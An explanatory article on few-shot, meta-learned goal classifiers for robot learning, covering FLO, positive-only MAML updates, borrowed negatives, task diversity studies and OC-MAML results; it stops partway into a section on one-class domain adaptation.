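# Few-shot and meta-learned goal classifiers for new tasks

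## What a goal classifier is and why it should learn from a few examples

A goal classifier, or success classifier, is a model that takes an observation, usually a camera image, and estimates the probability that a task is complete. Roboticists use one when a robot has to learn or plan from camera images and a program that recognises success is hard to write. A few-shot goal classifier trains on many other tasks, then learns a new one from a few successful examples, often five.

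*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), by Annie Xie, Avi Singh, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the first statement of the few-shot goal problem. Its example was a robot arm above a table, whose user wants a fork to the right of a plate.

### From observation to reward

The robot's observation is whatever its sensors deliver at one moment, here a single colour image of the table. A reward is a number that scores each moment, higher for better. In reinforcement learning the robot acts by trial and error and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so as to raise the expected total

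$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the length of the attempt and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Planning avoids trial and error on the task itself. A learned model predicts what the camera would see after each of many candidate action sequences, and a cost function scores the predictions. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) built a planner of this kind around a video-prediction model in *Visual Foresight*.

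Either way, something has to produce the score. Engineers have often solved this with extra hardware: Xie and colleagues list a thermal camera or a scale for pouring, motion capture to track a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each device serves one task. A goal classifier replaces the hardware with a function of the robot's own observation,

$$\hat{y} = f(o), \qquad \hat{y} \in [0,1],$$

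where $o$ is the image and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that it shows a success. For the fork task, $f$ should return a value near 1 for every image with the fork to the right of the plate, wherever the plate is and whatever the arm is doing, and a value near 0 for the rest. That probability, or some function of it, then becomes the reward or the planning cost.

Goal classifiers are appealing because people find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. But success has to be visible. A photograph can show where a fork lies, but not whether a screw is tight.

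### Why one goal image is a poor specification

A simpler approach is to photograph the table with the fork in place and have the robot act so that its camera image matches the photograph. The robot minimizes a distance such as $\lVert o - o_g \rVert$ between its current image $o$ and the goal image $o_g$, computed on raw pixels or on features that a neural network extracts from them.

Besides the fork and the plate, the photograph shows the arm and its shadow, which both cover many more pixels than the fork does. Ebert and colleagues report that the planner commonly fails by moving the arm to its position in the goal image and ignoring the smaller objects. Xie and colleagues show the same behaviour in an appendix, both for pixel distance and for distance between the features of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images).

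Better features have helped less than one might expect. *DOCK* (2026) tested feature distance as a planning cost with two modern pretrained vision models, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, on 21 tasks. With the arm absent from the images, planning with this cost solved at most 9 tasks, while planning with a learned cost that follows the object solved 15. Putting the arm back in view made the DINOv3 distance slightly better at ranking candidate plans, raising the correlation from 0.045 to 0.200. Presumably the arm's position indicates roughly where the object ended up, which is consistent with a cost dominated by the robot and the background.

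Distance to a goal image would be the wrong measure of success even if it ignored the arm. Let $G$ be the set of all images in which the fork lies to the right of the plate. A goal image is one member of $G$, and a distance to it penalises every other member for looking different, including scenes the user would accept. A goal classifier instead estimates whether an image belongs to $G$. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes the same point about robot tasks in general, defining a task's goal as a subset of the possible states of the environment rather than one state.

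Singh and colleagues designed a task to show this. A robot holding a book starts from a random position in front of a shelf with several open slots. With a goal classifier as its reward, the robot usually put the book in the nearest slot. They argue that with a goal image, it would have headed for the same slot from every starting position.

One could partly fix this by supplying several goal images and measuring the distance to the closest. Xie and colleagues did this for the distance-based methods they compared against, giving each method five images. This would be enough for a shelf with two free slots, but it helps much less with a goal like "right of the plate", where the plate, the fork and the arm can each be in any number of places.

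*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes goal images as over-specified and language as ambiguous. An instruction to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table leaves open where the fork goes, and a precise version has to give distances in centimetres. The paper proposes a hand-drawn sketch instead, from which the user can leave out irrelevant details. A handful of success examples can also show which details are irrelevant, because those details vary between examples. If the arm is somewhere different in each of five photographs, its position probably doesn't matter.

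Despite this, goal images are still used. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a predictive model with up to 8 billion parameters that plans by minimising the distance between its predicted features and those of a single goal image. The model can make a real robot grasp, lift and place objects, but they list the lack of text input among its limitations. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents an earlier model of the same type, similarly acknowledges that language may be a more natural way to state goals.

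Sometimes the robot needs the extra detail in a goal image. For picking up and placing an object, *V-JEPA 2* used two intermediate images before the final one. The first showed the object already in the gripper, because the gripper's pose matters at that step. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, uses generated images of the near future because an instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The objection to goal images therefore applies mainly to using one as the final goal of a task that many different scenes would satisfy, and much less to using images of the next few seconds.

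### What a separate classifier for each task costs

The usual way to build a goal classifier is to collect positive and negative examples of one task and train on them. This works and is still current practice. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples per task by steering the robot remotely. This took about five minutes, and the resulting classifiers were more than 95% accurate. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) used about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative examples for each of four assembly tasks. They trained a separate classifier for each task because success looks so different from one to the next.

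The few-shot approach may not be worth the trouble for a workstation with four tasks, since five minutes per task is not much. The argument for it depends on the number of tasks and on who does the teaching. A robot that has to learn hundreds of household chores needs those five minutes for each one, along with a person who can steer it, label the frames and collect more data when the classifier errs, as Luo and colleagues sometimes had to.

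Xie and colleagues describe negative examples as time-consuming and counter-intuitive for the average user to provide. They assume this and ran no user study, but it is plausible. A user can show "fork to the right of the plate" by putting the fork there, whereas a negative example could have the fork on the left, on the plate, under the plate, on the floor, or not in the picture at all.

The most helpful negative examples are near misses, and to choose them the user has to guess what mistakes the classifier will make. Johannsmeier and Narang, who are specialists, deliberately recorded half-inserted parts, crooked seating and memory modules touching the wrong slot, because such images reduce false positives (failures that the classifier scores as successes).

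Singh and colleagues reduced this work by taking the negatives from the robot's own practice and asking the user to label only 25 to 75 images during each training run. They still needed 80 success examples per task at the outset, though the method they extended usually used about 50,000 for image observations. The user must provide new examples and labels for every new task.

### Learning how to learn a goal

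A neural network cannot be trained from scratch on five photographs of successes, because a network that outputs "success" for every image fits all five perfectly. Information about what failure looks like has to come from elsewhere, and meta-learning gets it from other tasks.

Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it gets good at learning a new one from little data. Here, a task is one goal together with its labelled images. "Cup in front of the bowl" could be one task and "spoon to the left of the mug" another. Each task's images are split into a support set and a query set. The model learns the task from the few examples in the support set, say five positives. The query set contains other images of the same task, both positive and negative, for checking what the model has learned.

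Training then runs one loop inside another:

1. The inner loop starts from the model's current parameters and adapts them to one task, using only the support set. In the version that Xie and colleagues chose, this takes one or a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure of nudging parameters to reduce error.
2. The adapted classifier labels the query set.
3. The outer loop uses the errors on the query set to change the starting parameters, so that the next adaptation works better.

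Once the system has trained for many rounds over many tasks, the user provides five photographs of a fork to the right of a plate, and only the inner loop runs. The method still uses negatives, but the people who build the system supply them once, in advance, so the user doesn't have to. An ordinary goal classifier takes only an image $o$ as input, while a few-shot one also takes a support set, $\hat{y} = f(\mathcal{D}^{+}, o)$, where $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ is the set of positive examples for the new task.

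This can only work if tasks have something in common. Xie and colleagues note that if every task involved a completely distinct visual concept, meta-training would be unlikely to teach the model anything useful. They assume that practical goals share patterns. For example, success at rearranging objects depends on where the objects are relative to each other, not on the robot's pose. Success at putting an object into a container depends on whether the object is inside, regardless of where the container is.

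### Showing what success looks like, and showing how to reach it

The five photographs are success examples, which differ from demonstrations. A demonstration records the whole task, including the robot's actions when the robot is to imitate them. People usually produce one by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. A success example shows only an outcome, which the user can set up in any convenient way, such as laying the fork down themselves.

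Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) note in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that users can give examples of success for tasks they don't know how to solve. A person with two arms can arrange a scene for a one-armed robot, or find pictures of success on the internet. Demonstrations depend much more on the robot's body. Johannsmeier and Narang warn that a person guiding an arm by hand may move it at speeds and accelerations the robot cannot reproduce by itself, and much of their system exists to prevent this.

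A success example, however, doesn't show the robot how to reach the goal. The robot has to work that out through reinforcement learning or planning, and a motion that scrapes the fork across the plate can end in the same photograph as a gentle one. Many systems therefore use both success examples and demonstrations. Luo and colleagues took their reward from a classifier and also gave the robot 20 to 30 demonstrations to start from.

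The number of success examples also matters. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that with only one example, the problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries to reach one specified state, just as it would with a goal image. Extra photographs add variation, showing how successful states can differ.

How well a goal classifier can learn a new task from five photographs depends partly on what the model learns across earlier tasks. It might learn that the objects' relative positions matter and the robot arm does not, or it might learn only about the particular objects and tabletops in its training images.

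Five examples can leave the goal ambiguous. If the fork lies within a hand's breadth of the plate in all five, nothing in them rules out "close to the plate" as part of the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person tidying up mostly uses the shelf at eye level, and the robot wrongly infers that high shelves are better than low ones.

A classifier trained on objects placed side by side will still return a probability when the new task is very different, such as folding a napkin. The user cannot tell from that number alone whether it is meaningful.

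## Meta-training: the tasks, the labels and the objective

Xie and colleagues call their method Few-Shot Learning of Objectives, or FLO. It starts from a collection of tasks, each with a small dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ of images labelled 1 for success or 0 for failure. Meta-training uses these datasets to learn a single set of network parameters $\theta$, the starting point for every new goal.

### One round of meta-training

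Suppose one of the tasks is "cup in front of the bowl". A round of training on it goes as follows:

1. Pick the task $\mathcal{T}_i$ at random. (In practice a round can use a small batch of tasks.)
2. Draw $K$ successes at random from $\mathcal{D}_i$. These form the support set $\mathcal{D}_i^{+}$.
3. Draw a query set $\mathcal{Q}_i$ from the remaining images, both successes and failures.
4. Run the inner loop on the support set alone, which gives a classifier $g_i$ for this task.
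5. Run the outer loop: score $g_i$ on the query set, adjust $\theta$ and return to step 1.

Over many rounds this minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \sum_{(o_n,\,y_n)\,\in\,\mathcal{Q}_i} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n,\ f_L(\mathcal{D}_i^{+}, o_n;\theta)\big).$$

The first sum runs over tasks and the second over the query images of each task, where $o_n$ is an image and $y_n$ its label. The learner $f_L$ is the few-shot classifier $f(\mathcal{D}^{+}, o)$ with its parameters written out, so $g_i(o) = f_L(\mathcal{D}_i^{+}, o;\theta)$. All tasks share $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy,

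$$\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}) = -y\log\hat{y} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y}),$$

which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the image is a success and 2.3 when it is a failure.

Several kinds of meta-learner could serve as $f_L$, including a recurrent network that takes the support set as input. Xie and colleagues chose model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which is gradient-based, because they wanted a method that needs little meta-training data. With any meta-learner, the support and query sets must not overlap, or the network could score well on the successes by recognising the five images from the support set.

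The support set contains only positives, so step 4 is the same operation in meta-training as it is later, when a user supplies five photographs of a new goal. The query set also contains negatives, so a classifier that labels everything a success does badly on it. In the object-arrangement data, about 45 of the 65 images left after drawing five positives are failures. The outer loop therefore favours values of $\theta$ from which five positives lead to a classifier that also rejects failures.

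### Three datasets

Xie and colleagues built one dataset for arranging real objects on a table, one for shaping a simulated rope, and one for finding objects in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment.

| | Object arrangement | Rope shaping | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 122 | 360 | 100 |
| Positives per task | about 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Negatives per task | about 45 | positives of other tasks | 50, plus positives of other tasks |
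| Extra negatives shared by all tasks | – | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unique images | 5,490 | 11,800 | 10,200 |

The arrangement data consists of photographs of randomly chosen pairs of objects, with each pair placed in many relative positions. A task is one relation between two particular objects, such as the first being to the left of the second. The labels include more negatives than positives because there are more ways to fail than to succeed. The same photograph can serve several tasks, so there are fewer images than labels.

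An automated procedure generates the rope tasks. A simulated gripper moves at random until one of the pearls that make up the rope is more than 10 cm from where it started, and the rope's shape at that moment becomes a new task. To produce positives, the procedure moves the rope around the table, gives it one of five colours and slightly perturbs its shape. The shared negatives come from further random actions.

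Each navigation task has a target object and four distractors, all placed at random. The positives are views from 70 to 90 units away from the target, facing within 30 degrees of it. The task's own negatives cover the same range of angles but are taken from 100 to 200 units away. The shared pool of negatives adds views from random actions and views of walls and corners.

### What the network learns to ignore

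In every arrangement image the robot arm is in a random position, and about a third of the images also contain randomly placed distractor objects. If the researchers had moved the arm out of view after each successful placement, its absence would have predicted success in every task, and the network would probably have learned to rely on that cue. Because the arm's position is random, it carries no information about the label, and a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes on the query set.

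This also deals with coincidences among the five positives. If the arm is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the image, it will be in the same half in all five about one time in 16. Those five images alone are not enough to determine whether this is chance or part of the goal. Over thousands of rounds, such coincidences never help on the query set, but the relative position of the two objects does. The outer loop therefore favours parameters that make the classifier adapt to the objects' relative position rather than to the arm's position.

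The rope data work in the same way. Colour and position vary within a task while the shape stays nearly fixed, and the small perturbations show how much deviation from the shape is acceptable.

These choices also limit which goals a user can express later. A network that has learned to ignore colour will probably not learn "the red rope in a circle" from five photographs of red ropes. Ebert and colleagues consider it an advantage that a goal classifier can ignore where objects are on the table, but that would be a problem for a user who wants the plate in the middle.

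### Borrowing negatives from other tasks

Using one task's successes as another task's failures saves a lot of labelling. The 10,800 rope positives can supply negatives for all 360 tasks at no extra cost. It is safe as long as the goals don't overlap. If $G_i$ is the set of images that satisfy task $i$, then borrowing from task $j$ mislabels a fraction

$$P(o \in G_i \mid o \in G_j)$$

of the borrowed images, because they are successes for both tasks.

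Everyday goals often overlap. A cup in front of a bowl and slightly to its left satisfies both "in front of" and "to the left of". Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in the arrangement data by labelling the photographs for each task. Their rope procedure looks more vulnerable, since it starts a new task once a pearl has moved 10 cm, even though the rope's position isn't supposed to matter. If the gripper dragged the whole rope sideways without bending it, two tasks would have the same rope shape, and the procedure would label each task's successes as failures for the other. This is probably rare, but such mislabelling may happen more often in navigation, because VizDoom has few objects and a close view of one task's target can also show another's.

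Some mislabelling is tolerable. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, gave each image in an image-classification benchmark a 20% chance of a wrong label. MAML still learned, but it was less accurate and needed more images per class to do its best than it did with correct labels. Those errors were random, whereas errors from borrowing always mark a success as a failure, so they should make the classifier too strict.

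Borrowed negatives can also help keep the meta-learner from ignoring the support set, which may matter more than the saving. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes how a meta-learner can ignore the support set if a single model can solve all the training tasks. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) defines tasks as mutually exclusive when no single model can solve them all at once.

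In the navigation data, if each task had only its own negatives, a network could do fairly well on all of them by outputting "success" whenever any object is close, whatever the target. Once close views of other targets count as failures, the network has to use the five positives to identify the target. Image-classification benchmarks usually get the same effect by shuffling the class labels from task to task. A goal classifier's labels can't be shuffled because 1 always has to mean success, so the same image has to be a success in one task and a failure in another.

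### What the labels cost

The arrangement data contain about $122 \times (25 + 45) = 8{,}540$ labels, counting an image twice if two tasks use it. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how many labels a separate classifier would need for each new task. If it needs $n$ labels and FLO needs 5, the initial outlay is recovered after

$$N = \frac{8{,}540}{n-5}$$

new tasks. Assuming $n = 70$, the number of labels in each meta-training task, $N$ is about 131. Assuming $n = 1{,}000$, it is about 9. Both values of $n$ are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The 105 to 155 labels per task that Singh and colleagues needed would put the figure between 57 and 85.

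The formula also treats all labels as equally hard to collect. Luo and colleagues collected examples by steering a robot, and at their rate 8,540 would take little more than half an hour. Placing objects by hand and photographing each arrangement must be far slower. For the rope, software produced the labels, so the main effort was writing the simulation. Finally, the comparison assumes that the few-shot classifier is as accurate as a separate one and that the new tasks resemble the 122 old ones.

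### How many tasks, and how varied

The same number of labels could have covered more tasks with fewer labels each, or fewer tasks with more labels each. The evidence on which works better comes mostly from few-shot image classification rather than from goal classifiers. A typical task in that field is to tell five classes of photographs apart.

Having too few tasks clearly hurts. Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation*, trained MAML on miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. With five examples per class, accuracy on new classes was 63.0% after training on 64 classes and 52.1% after training on 12. On DermNet, a collection of skin-disease images, it was 69.2% with 150 training classes and 60.6% with 30. Twelve classes still give 792 different five-class tasks, so recombining the same material is a poor substitute for new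 material. (Fewer classes also meant fewer images, which probably explains part of the drop.)

Yao and colleagues recovered some of the loss by blending pairs of tasks into artificial ones, which raised the 12-class result to 55.2%. They blended these images by pasting part of one picture into another, which seems risky for goals that depend on where objects are.

Cioba and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of labels among tasks. They found that when the total was large, MAML did best with about 7 images per class on one benchmark and 10 on another, or 35 to 50 labels per task. Accuracy changed little around the optimum. FLO uses 70 labels per arrangement task, which is above this range, but the figures aren't directly comparable because FLO's tasks have two classes and more failures than successes.

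Researchers disagree more about diversity. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed a way to measure it. They fit the last layer of a fixed network to each task and record which of the network's weights are most informative for that task, which gives a vector $v_\tau$. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark $B$ is the average cosine distance $d$ between the vectors of two randomly chosen tasks:

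$$\mathrm{div}(B) = E_{\tau_1,\tau_2 \sim B}\big[d(v_{\tau_1}, v_{\tau_2})\big].$$

Two popular benchmarks, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, scored only 0.06 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On both, MAML was about as accurate as transfer learning, which trains one ordinary classifier on all the training classes and then refits its last layer for each new task. On miniImageNet, MAML reached 62.4% and transfer learning 60.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

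It is unclear whether more diverse tasks would favour meta-learning. In a synthetic test in the same paper, transfer learning overtook meta-learning as diversity rose. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite on 21 benchmarks, with MAML doing better on the more diverse ones and transfer learning on the rest. Both average differences were about 0.1 standard deviations, too small to decide between the methods. The comparisons also gave transfer learning examples of every class in the new task, whereas a user of FLO supplies only positives.

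*The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) tested whether more diverse training tasks make a meta-learner more accurate. It compared eight ways of choosing tasks, using six meta-learning methods and four datasets. Drawing one batch of tasks at the start and reusing it throughout, with fresh images each time, worked nearly as well as sampling new tasks uniformly. Seeking out varied tasks gave no significant overall gain and sometimes hurt performance. *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2020) kept the support sets fixed during training, which almost always improved performance. FLO, by contrast, draws a new support set each time.

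By contrast, *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda, 2025) found that accuracy rose with diversity across twelve image datasets, with $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.42 depending on the model. The study did not control for the amount of data, so differences in dataset size may explain some of the increase.

Much of the disagreement over task diversity seems to depend on how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) found that reducing diversity could help on standard benchmarks, but that uniform or high-diversity sampling usually did better when the test images came from a different dataset. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) tested models on whole image domains left out of training. Adding training datasets improved results on all of them, but only modestly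 where simple low-level features were enough.

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Sampling for diversity lowered performance on a benchmark where it favoured training tasks unlike the test tasks, and raised performance on one where it favoured similar tasks. If this carries over to goal classifiers, someone collecting training tasks for a table-setting robot should begin with the arrangements people are likely to ask for. Adding more kinds of crockery would probably improve the classifier, but adding 360 rope shapes might not.

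## Learning a new goal from positive examples alone

Because the user supplies only successes, every label in the inner loop is 1 and the cross-entropy reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}^{+}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K}\log f(o_n;\theta),$$

where $f(o;\theta)$ is the network's output for image $o$. Answering "success" every time brings this loss to zero, and a network can do so by raising one number, the bias of its last layer, which adds the same amount to every image's score.

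Methods that don't output a yes or no have the same problem. Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, trains a network to map its positive examples into as small a sphere as possible and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. Dahia and Pamplona Segundo (2020), in *Meta Learning for Few-Shot One-class Classification*, point out that a network mapping every image to the same point would satisfy this objective perfectly. Deep SVDD tries to prevent this by forbidding bias terms. Meta-learning leaves the network unrestricted and chooses its starting parameters instead.

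### Successes in the inner loop, both classes in the outer loop

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write one inner step of MAML for task $i$ as

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{S_i}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{S_i}$ is the loss on the support set and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop then updates the starting point using the query loss of the adapted parameters:

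$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{Q_i}(\theta_i').$$

The outer loop computes the loss at $\theta_i'$ but takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, so it has to differentiate through the inner step. By the chain rule, for a single task,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Q}(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H_S\big)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{Q}(\theta'),$$

where $H_S$ is the Hessian of the support loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. This costs an extra backward pass through the network. In return, the method adds no parameters to the model and works with any network that gradient descent can train.

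For classification, standard MAML puts $K$ examples of every class in the support set. Grant (2017), in *Concept acquisition through meta-learning*, presented a version for learning from positives. Finn (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, a talk that covers this joint work, gives the key idea: the inner loss can differ from the outer loss. Xie and colleagues took FLO's positive-only support sets and mixed query sets from this version. For a new task $j$ the update is

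$$\theta_j' = \theta + \alpha \sum_{n=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log f(o_n;\theta).$$

The user's photographs enter only through this sum, so everything the classifier knows about failure has to be in $\theta$ already.

Finn also gives a Bayesian interpretation. For a linear model, a few steps of gradient descent find the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, and the same is approximately true for a deep network. On this view, $\theta$ encodes what goals usually look like, and the five photographs shift that estimate a little. This also suggests keeping the inner loop short, because with only positive examples, more steps keep pushing the classifier towards "success".

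### A classifier with two parameters

A small model shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose the network has reduced each image to a single feature $x$, which equals $+1$ when the fork is to the right of the plate. The classifier is $\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score $wx+b$, called the logit, into a probability. Training uses a step size of 1 and starts at $w=0$ and $b=-3$, so every image initially gets a probability of about 0.05.

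The user provides five positives, all at $x=+1$. Each one pushes both $w$ and $b$ up by $1-\sigma(-3)\approx 0.953$. The total is 4.76, which gives $w=4.76$ and $b=1.76$. What happens to failures depends on how the features encode them:

| Starting bias and support set | Success, $x=+1$ | Failure encoded as $x=0$ | Failure encoded as $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=-3$, five positives | 0.9985 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
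| $b=-7$, five positives | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| $b=-7$, ten positives | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

If failures are at $x=-1$, the increases in $w$ and $b$ cancel, so their score doesn't change. If they are at $x=0$, $w$ has no effect on their score, but the increase in $b$ raises it enough to make them false positives. Starting from $b=-7$ fixes this, because the same increase no longer raises the score at $x=0$ above one half.

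Deep networks behave similarly. If $z(o)$ is the logit of image $o$, a small inner step changes the logit of any other image $o'$ by about

$$\Delta z(o') \approx \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{K}\big(1-f(o_n)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z(o_n)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(o').$$

An image's score therefore rises more the more its gradient overlaps with the gradients of the successes. Meta-training has to find either features for which failures overlap little with successes, or a starting bias low enough that failures are still classified as failures despite the overlap.

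The last row of the table shows that an initialization tuned for five positives can produce false positives when given ten. FLO's update sums over the examples, so ten photographs produce a gradient about twice as large as five. Averaging the gradient or varying $K$ during meta-training would avoid this. Taking more steps can also cause false positives. With $b=-7$ and five positives, the predicted probability at $x=0$ would rise above one half after roughly a hundred further steps.

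### Why the two gradients have to agree

*Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning* (Frikha, Krompaß and colleagues, 2020) analysed why this division of the data works. Its method, OC-MAML, also adapts on positives, then computes the outer loss on a batch with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The analysis builds on an expansion of the MAML gradient from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018).

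Let $g_S$ and $g_Q$ be the gradients of the support and query losses at the starting point $\theta$, and let $H_S$ and $H_Q$ be the Hessians there. After the inner step, the query gradient is approximately $g_Q - \alpha H_Q g_S$. Multiplying by $(I-\alpha H_S)$ and dropping terms in $\alpha^2$ gives

$$g_{\text{MAML}} \approx g_Q - \alpha H_Q g_S - \alpha H_S g_Q = \nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}_Q - \alpha\, g_S\cdot g_Q\big).$$

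The first term improves the classifier before any adaptation. The other two increase the inner product $g_S\cdot g_Q$, which measures how much a small step on the support set reduces the query loss.

Standard MAML uses balanced support sets, so it aligns the gradients of one balanced batch with those of another. This doesn't guarantee that a gradient step on successes alone will improve the classifier. OC-MAML aligns the gradient from successes with the gradient from a balanced batch, which suits a user who provides only five photographs of success.

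The argument also shows what cheaper methods lose. First-order MAML (FOMAML) saves computation by replacing $(I-\alpha H_S)$ with the identity, which leaves

$$g_{\text{FOMAML}} \approx g_Q - \alpha H_Q g_S.$$

The missing term, $H_S g_Q$, gives the change in $\theta$ that turns the support gradient towards the query gradient, while the remaining term turns the query gradient towards the support gradient. When both batches come from the same distribution, the two terms are equal on average, so FOMAML still increases the inner product, but at half the strength. Nichol and colleagues note that FOMAML worked nearly as well as full MAML on miniImageNet. When the support batch contains only successes and the query batch contains both classes, the terms are no longer equal, and FOMAML lacks the one that would change the gradient computed from the successes. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm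 with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias in FOMAML's gradient as irreducible.

Reptile, another first-order method, trains on a task for several steps and moves the starting point towards the result. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) interprets this as a first-order gradient of the loss accumulated along the whole training path, whereas FOMAML uses only the loss at the end. In the one-class version that Frikha and colleagues tested, every batch except the last contains only positives. The expansion then includes $g_S$ by itself, which trains the starting point to predict "success". This probably explains why that version performed so badly.

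The expansion holds only for small steps, so alignment at the starting point is not enough. In the two-parameter example with $b=-3$ and a query batch of one success and one failure, the cosine similarity between $g_S$ and $g_Q$ is above 0.99 for both encodings of failure. It is slightly higher for $x=0$, the encoding that produces the false positive. The step is too large, which MAML can correct for during training because it uses the actual query loss after the step.

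### How much the positive-only version helps

Frikha and colleagues turned standard datasets into yes-or-no tasks by treating one class as the positives and other classes as the negatives. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, MNIST contains digits, and Sawtooth is a set of synthetic signals. Half of each test set was positive, so guessing gives 50%. Each cell shows accuracy in percent after adapting to 2 and to 10 positives:

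| Method | miniImageNet | Omniglot | MNIST | Sawtooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 50.2 / 51.2 | 50.6 / 50.4 | 51.2 / 53.6 | 50.1 / 50.5 |
| Reptile | 51.6 / 57.1 | 56.3 / 76.3 | 71.1 / 89.8 | 69.1 / 81.6 |
| FOMAML | 53.3 / 59.5 | 78.8 / 93.7 | 80.7 / 91.1 | 75.1 / 80.2 |
| MAML | 62.3 / 65.5 | 91.4 / 96.3 | 85.5 / 92.2 | 81.1 / 86.0 |
| One-class Reptile | 51.9 / 53.2 | 52.1 / 51.0 | 51.3 / 51.4 | 51.6 / 53.2 |
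| One-class FOMAML | 55.7 / 66.1 | 74.7 / 87.5 | 79.1 / 91.8 | 58.6 / 73.2 |
| OC-MAML | 69.1 / 76.2 | 96.6 / 97.6 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 96.6 / 95.7 |

The one-class SVM, a classical method that draws a boundary using only the positives, performs near chance throughout. OC-MAML has the highest accuracy in every column. It beats standard MAML by 7 to 11 points on miniImageNet, but by only 1 to 5 on Omniglot. Standard MAML was at a disadvantage because it trained with both classes in the support set and then had to adapt using only one.

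The measured gradients mostly fit the theory. On miniImageNet, the cosine similarity between the gradients of a positive-only batch and a balanced batch was 0.42 for OC-MAML, 0.28 for MAML and 0.26 for one-class FOMAML. On Sawtooth, it was 0.92 for OC-MAML and 0.01 for MAML. But MAML reached 81% to 86% on Sawtooth, so a classifier can learn something from positives even when these gradients are poorly aligned at the start.

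Batch normalisation complicates the comparison. It rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. For each dataset, the table shows the better of two architectures, one with batch normalisation and one without. On Omniglot with 10 positives, one-class FOMAML fell from 87.5% to 53.2% without batch normalisation, while OC-MAML fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. Frikha and colleagues attribute the benefit of batch normalisation to reduced interference between the two gradients. It may also help for a simpler reason. They computed the mean and variance from the positives alone and reused them for the test images, which gives the network information about the positives before any gradient step.

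Batch normalisation can also hurt performance. Given two Sawtooth examples, OC-MAML scored 51.3% with it and 96.6% without. FLO's network instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features separately and so doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

The same paper also tests OC-MAML on real sensor recordings from a milling machine, with normal operation as the positives and faults as the negatives. Given ten normal recordings, OC-MAML reached F1 scores (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) of 80.0% to 95.9% on six operations. Some meta-training tasks had only two to four faulty recordings, all used in the outer loop. This suggests that a goal classifier might need fewer negatives per task than FLO's 45, though recordings from one machine vary much less than photographs of a kitchen table.

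### When the positives also show a new setting

Five photographs of a fork beside a plate also show the user's kitchen, lighting and camera angle. *One-Class Domain Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Holly, Bierweiler and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a classifier can adapt to a new setting from examples of only one class there. The support set again contains one class and the query set contains all classes, but each meta-training task is the same classification problem in a different setting.

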